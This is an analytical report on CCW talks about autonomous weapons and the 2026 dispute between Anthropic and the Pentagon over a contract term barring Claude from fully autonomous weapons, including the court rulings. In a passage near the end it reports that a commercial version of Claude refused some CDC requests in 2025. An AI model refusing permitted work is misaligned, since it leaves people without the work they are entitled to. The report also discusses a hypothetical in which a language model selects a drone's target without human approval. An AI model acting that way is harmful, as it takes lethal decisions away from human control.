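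The conference endorsed the September elements and told the experts to turn them into a full text by consensus. That text must set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts must also consider whether IHL needs codifying or developing. They will meet for ten days in 2027, beginning on 1 March, and ten days in 2028, when they will report to the CCW's members. In that report, they must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

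Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the recommendation also requires consensus, so the United States or Russia can stop the experts from recommending a binding protocol.

The United Nations General Assembly offers another route to a treaty because it votes by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty negotiated without those states could still influence what armies consider acceptable, but, like a CCW protocol, it would bind only the states that joined. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers,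 adopted before anyone had used such weapons in war, had 111 parties by May 2026.

The November decision left open whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and how long control must last. Under the September report, people should be able to stop or disable a weapon where possible, so the experts still have to decide whether a munition deliberately built without a recall link would meet that condition.

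## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disagreed over a contract. Anthropic wanted to keep a term that prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, though it also said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The government then blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws. A court in California has ruled against one blacklisting and a court in Washington has upheld the other, but neither court ruled on autonomous weapons.

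### From a contract term to a blacklist

The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let military users do more with it than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, without treating these terms as a danger.

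- In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.
- On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.
- On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act.
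- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about new contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

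The law Hegseth cited in the letter to Anthropic defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

### Four wordings and one drone

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the blacklisting and published a different clause in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

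A hypothetical case shows how the wordings differ. A commander approves a square of countryside ten kilometres across and sends in an armed drone. A language model on a distant server analyses the drone's video, selects one lorry out of thirty vehicles and sends the drone an order to attack it, without anyone approving the choice of lorry.

| Source | Wording | Does it allow the attack? |
|---|---|---|
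| Anthropic's exception | No weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely" and select and engage targets automatically | Probably not, unless someone is watching and can stop the drone |
| Pentagon's statement | Does not want weapons that operate without human involvement | Yes, since a commander chose the area |
| OpenAI's contract | The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Probably, since American policy does not clearly require human control |
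| OpenAI's "red line" | No use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No |

The drone clearly meets the second half of Anthropic's definition. Whether it meets the first half depends on the word "entirely". An officer with an abort button would be on the loop, not out of it, so the drone would fall outside the definition even if the officer had only seconds to use it. A Pentagon lawyer could also argue that the commander who chose the square was in the loop. Anthropic can hardly have meant that, because somebody chooses an area for almost every weapon, but Amodei's wording does not rule out that reading.

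The Pentagon's statement is the weakest of the four, because "involvement" could mean almost anything a person does before the attack. The department also says only what it wants, without promising it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic excluded. Like Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons, that intention could be sincere and still leave the department free to use the drone.

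OpenAI's clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control, so the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI also relies partly on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Depending on the cloud is a practical obstacle because an enemy can jam the link to the server, but while the link works, a model on the server can choose the target.

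OpenAI also says that cleared employees will be "in the loop". It describes them as engineers who help the government and researchers who improve the systems over time. A reader who knows the phrase from discussions of weapons could easily mistake them for people who approve attacks.

OpenAI does have better means of enforcement than Anthropic had. It runs its own safety software on the system and says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its restriction technically. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more practical power to interrupt its work than the one it blacklisted.

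OpenAI and its critics disagree about what would happen if the rules changed. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that this appears to be wrong, given the published language and long-standing American contract law. The wording gives this argument some support, because it includes the directive's date in a sentence about testing but no date in the sentence about human control. This matters because the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June.

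### Anthropic's conditional reason

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not argue that a machine should never choose whom to kill. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted.

He gave a different reason for the other exception, mass domestic surveillance, which he called "incompatible with democratic values". A more capable model would make that problem worse. His objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as models became more reliable, and a sufficiently reliable model would remove most of it.

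Amodei did not say how much reliability would be enough. In the exam of easy questions described earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was usually right on a single try, but it was much less likely to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The exam did not measure targeting errors, but it suggests that Amodei's concern was still reasonable late in 2026, at least for a weapon that would have to interpret thousands of images in a crowded town.

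The concern is less convincing for a weapon that looks for warships in an empty sea. Anthropic's exception does not distinguish between the two cases, although an exception based on reliability arguably should. A narrower term could have prohibited using Claude to select targets near civilians and allowed other uses once the weapon had passed agreed tests. But a company that cannot see how the military uses its model would struggle to check compliance with such a term, which is a good reason to prefer a simpler one.

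Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be relied on to "exercise the critical judgment" that professional troops show. This wording suggests that a weapon could exercise such judgment with enough oversight. If oversight means that a person examines each target, that person is exercising the judgment and the weapon is no longer fully autonomous. If it means testing and monitoring, the weapon may become more accurate, but nobody weighs the particular attack.

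Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Catholic theologians supported the company in court, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching. The Holy See objects that a machine is not a moral agent, however well it performs. The theologians would therefore have no reason to drop that objection if Anthropic decided that Claude was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

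### Who should set the limits

Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights, and Hegseth wrote that the decision does not belong to "unelected tech executives". The argument is serious, despite the insults that surrounded it. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Amodei. If every supplier added its own restrictions, officers would have to keep track of several companies' rules during a war, and a company might interpret a vague word like "entirely" at a critical moment. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a statement carried by WFMD that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if it builds them into sensitive systems.

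The Pentagon also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Lin's order does not name the operation, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes reports that American forces used Claude when they captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use the executive had asked about. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

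Amodei accepts that the military, not a company, should make military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This is a fair description of a fixed restriction, because a company that refuses to supply its product for one purpose is not commanding anyone, and the Pentagon can buy from another company. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

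But the distinction no longer holds if an officer has to phone the company during an operation. Whoever answered would be making an operational decision, probably with less information than the officer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Michael's account of the call describes an offer to relax those terms. Even so, the Pentagon had good reason to dislike the arrangement, because a restriction that Anthropic could waive by phone would give the company more influence over operations than one without exceptions.

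A weakness of the democratic argument is that elected representatives have set few of the relevant limits. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite. The argument therefore supports legislation, such as the rules in the Senate committee's June draft, better than it supports leaving the matter to Hegseth.

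### How much "lawful" rules out

A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not guarantee that a person approves each attack. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not require such approval. No rule of international humanitarian law explicitly requires it for each target, although Asaro and others argue that the duty is implicit. The drone's attack on the lorry could therefore be lawful if the weapon had passed its reviews and the commander had good grounds to expect only enemy vehicles in the square. By accepting "all lawful uses", Anthropic would have agreed to let Claude select the lorry as a target under those conditions.

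The Pentagon could reply that the law already deals with Amodei's concern. An attack with a weapon that cannot distinguish military lorries from civilian ones would be illegal, and the directive requires realistic tests, which Claude should fail if it is as unreliable as Amodei thinks. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about who should judge Claude's reliability. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, but less about the conditions in which the Pentagon would use it.

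This is a good reply, but the government's lawyers undermined it. At a hearing in July, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If they were right, the Pentagon's tests also protect less well against a model that selects the wrong lorry. OpenAI's models would have the same problem, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

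None of the wordings would prevent nominal approval. The operator in the earlier example, who clears dozens of red boxes at ten seconds each, is in the loop, so Anthropic's exception would not apply. On the first day of the war with Iran, the day after Trump and Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, Claude worked with Maven, the targeting software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. A person apparently approved that target, so the strike would not have breached the exception, whatever Claude contributed to it. In his February statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude that Anthropic supported.

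In April, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within autonomous weapons, so Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about a use that may not yet exist. Settling the rules for such weapons before anyone builds them is sensible. But people were already using Claude to help prepare strikes, and the exception for fully autonomous weapons did not require them to know more about a target or spend longer on it.

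### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the first law. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims:

- The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment.
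- It had given Anthropic no proper notice or chance to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
- Hegseth had misused the law on supply-chain risks, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. In his four-page memo, the only risk analysis in the record, Michael wrote that the danger had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the August ruling, the government no longer defended this claim. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

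The case in Washington concerned a designation under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April, the appeals court there refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. Lin's injunction covered the designation under the first law and remained in force, although the Congressional Research Service describes the appeals court's order as undoing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, which cites only the 2018 act.

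On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to build Claude into military systems was a risk under the act. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

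The two rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. Lin read the first law as requiring an adversary. Anthropic complains that the majority's reading of the 2018 act requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But the courts also reached opposite conclusions about free speech and due process, which the wording of the two acts does not fully explain.

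Katsas's concern can be reconciled with Lin's findings, because a model's training may cause it to reject a request even if Anthropic cannot switch the model off once it is deployed. This happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Claude would fail during a battle, because the Pentagon used a separate version and the ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term.

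Both disputes continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August, at both sides' request, until the Washington court ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against the August ruling too, but no appeal had been publicly confirmed by early December. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act,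 while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on Anthropic across the government and among contractors.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, or whether a person must approve each attack. Lin's reasoning about retaliation would equally protect a company that had criticised the Pentagon for being too cautious about autonomous weapons. The majority in Washington accepted that relying on a supplier with restrictions could be risky, but that does not mean the restrictions were wrong. Lin also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon could ask another company for a model to select targets.
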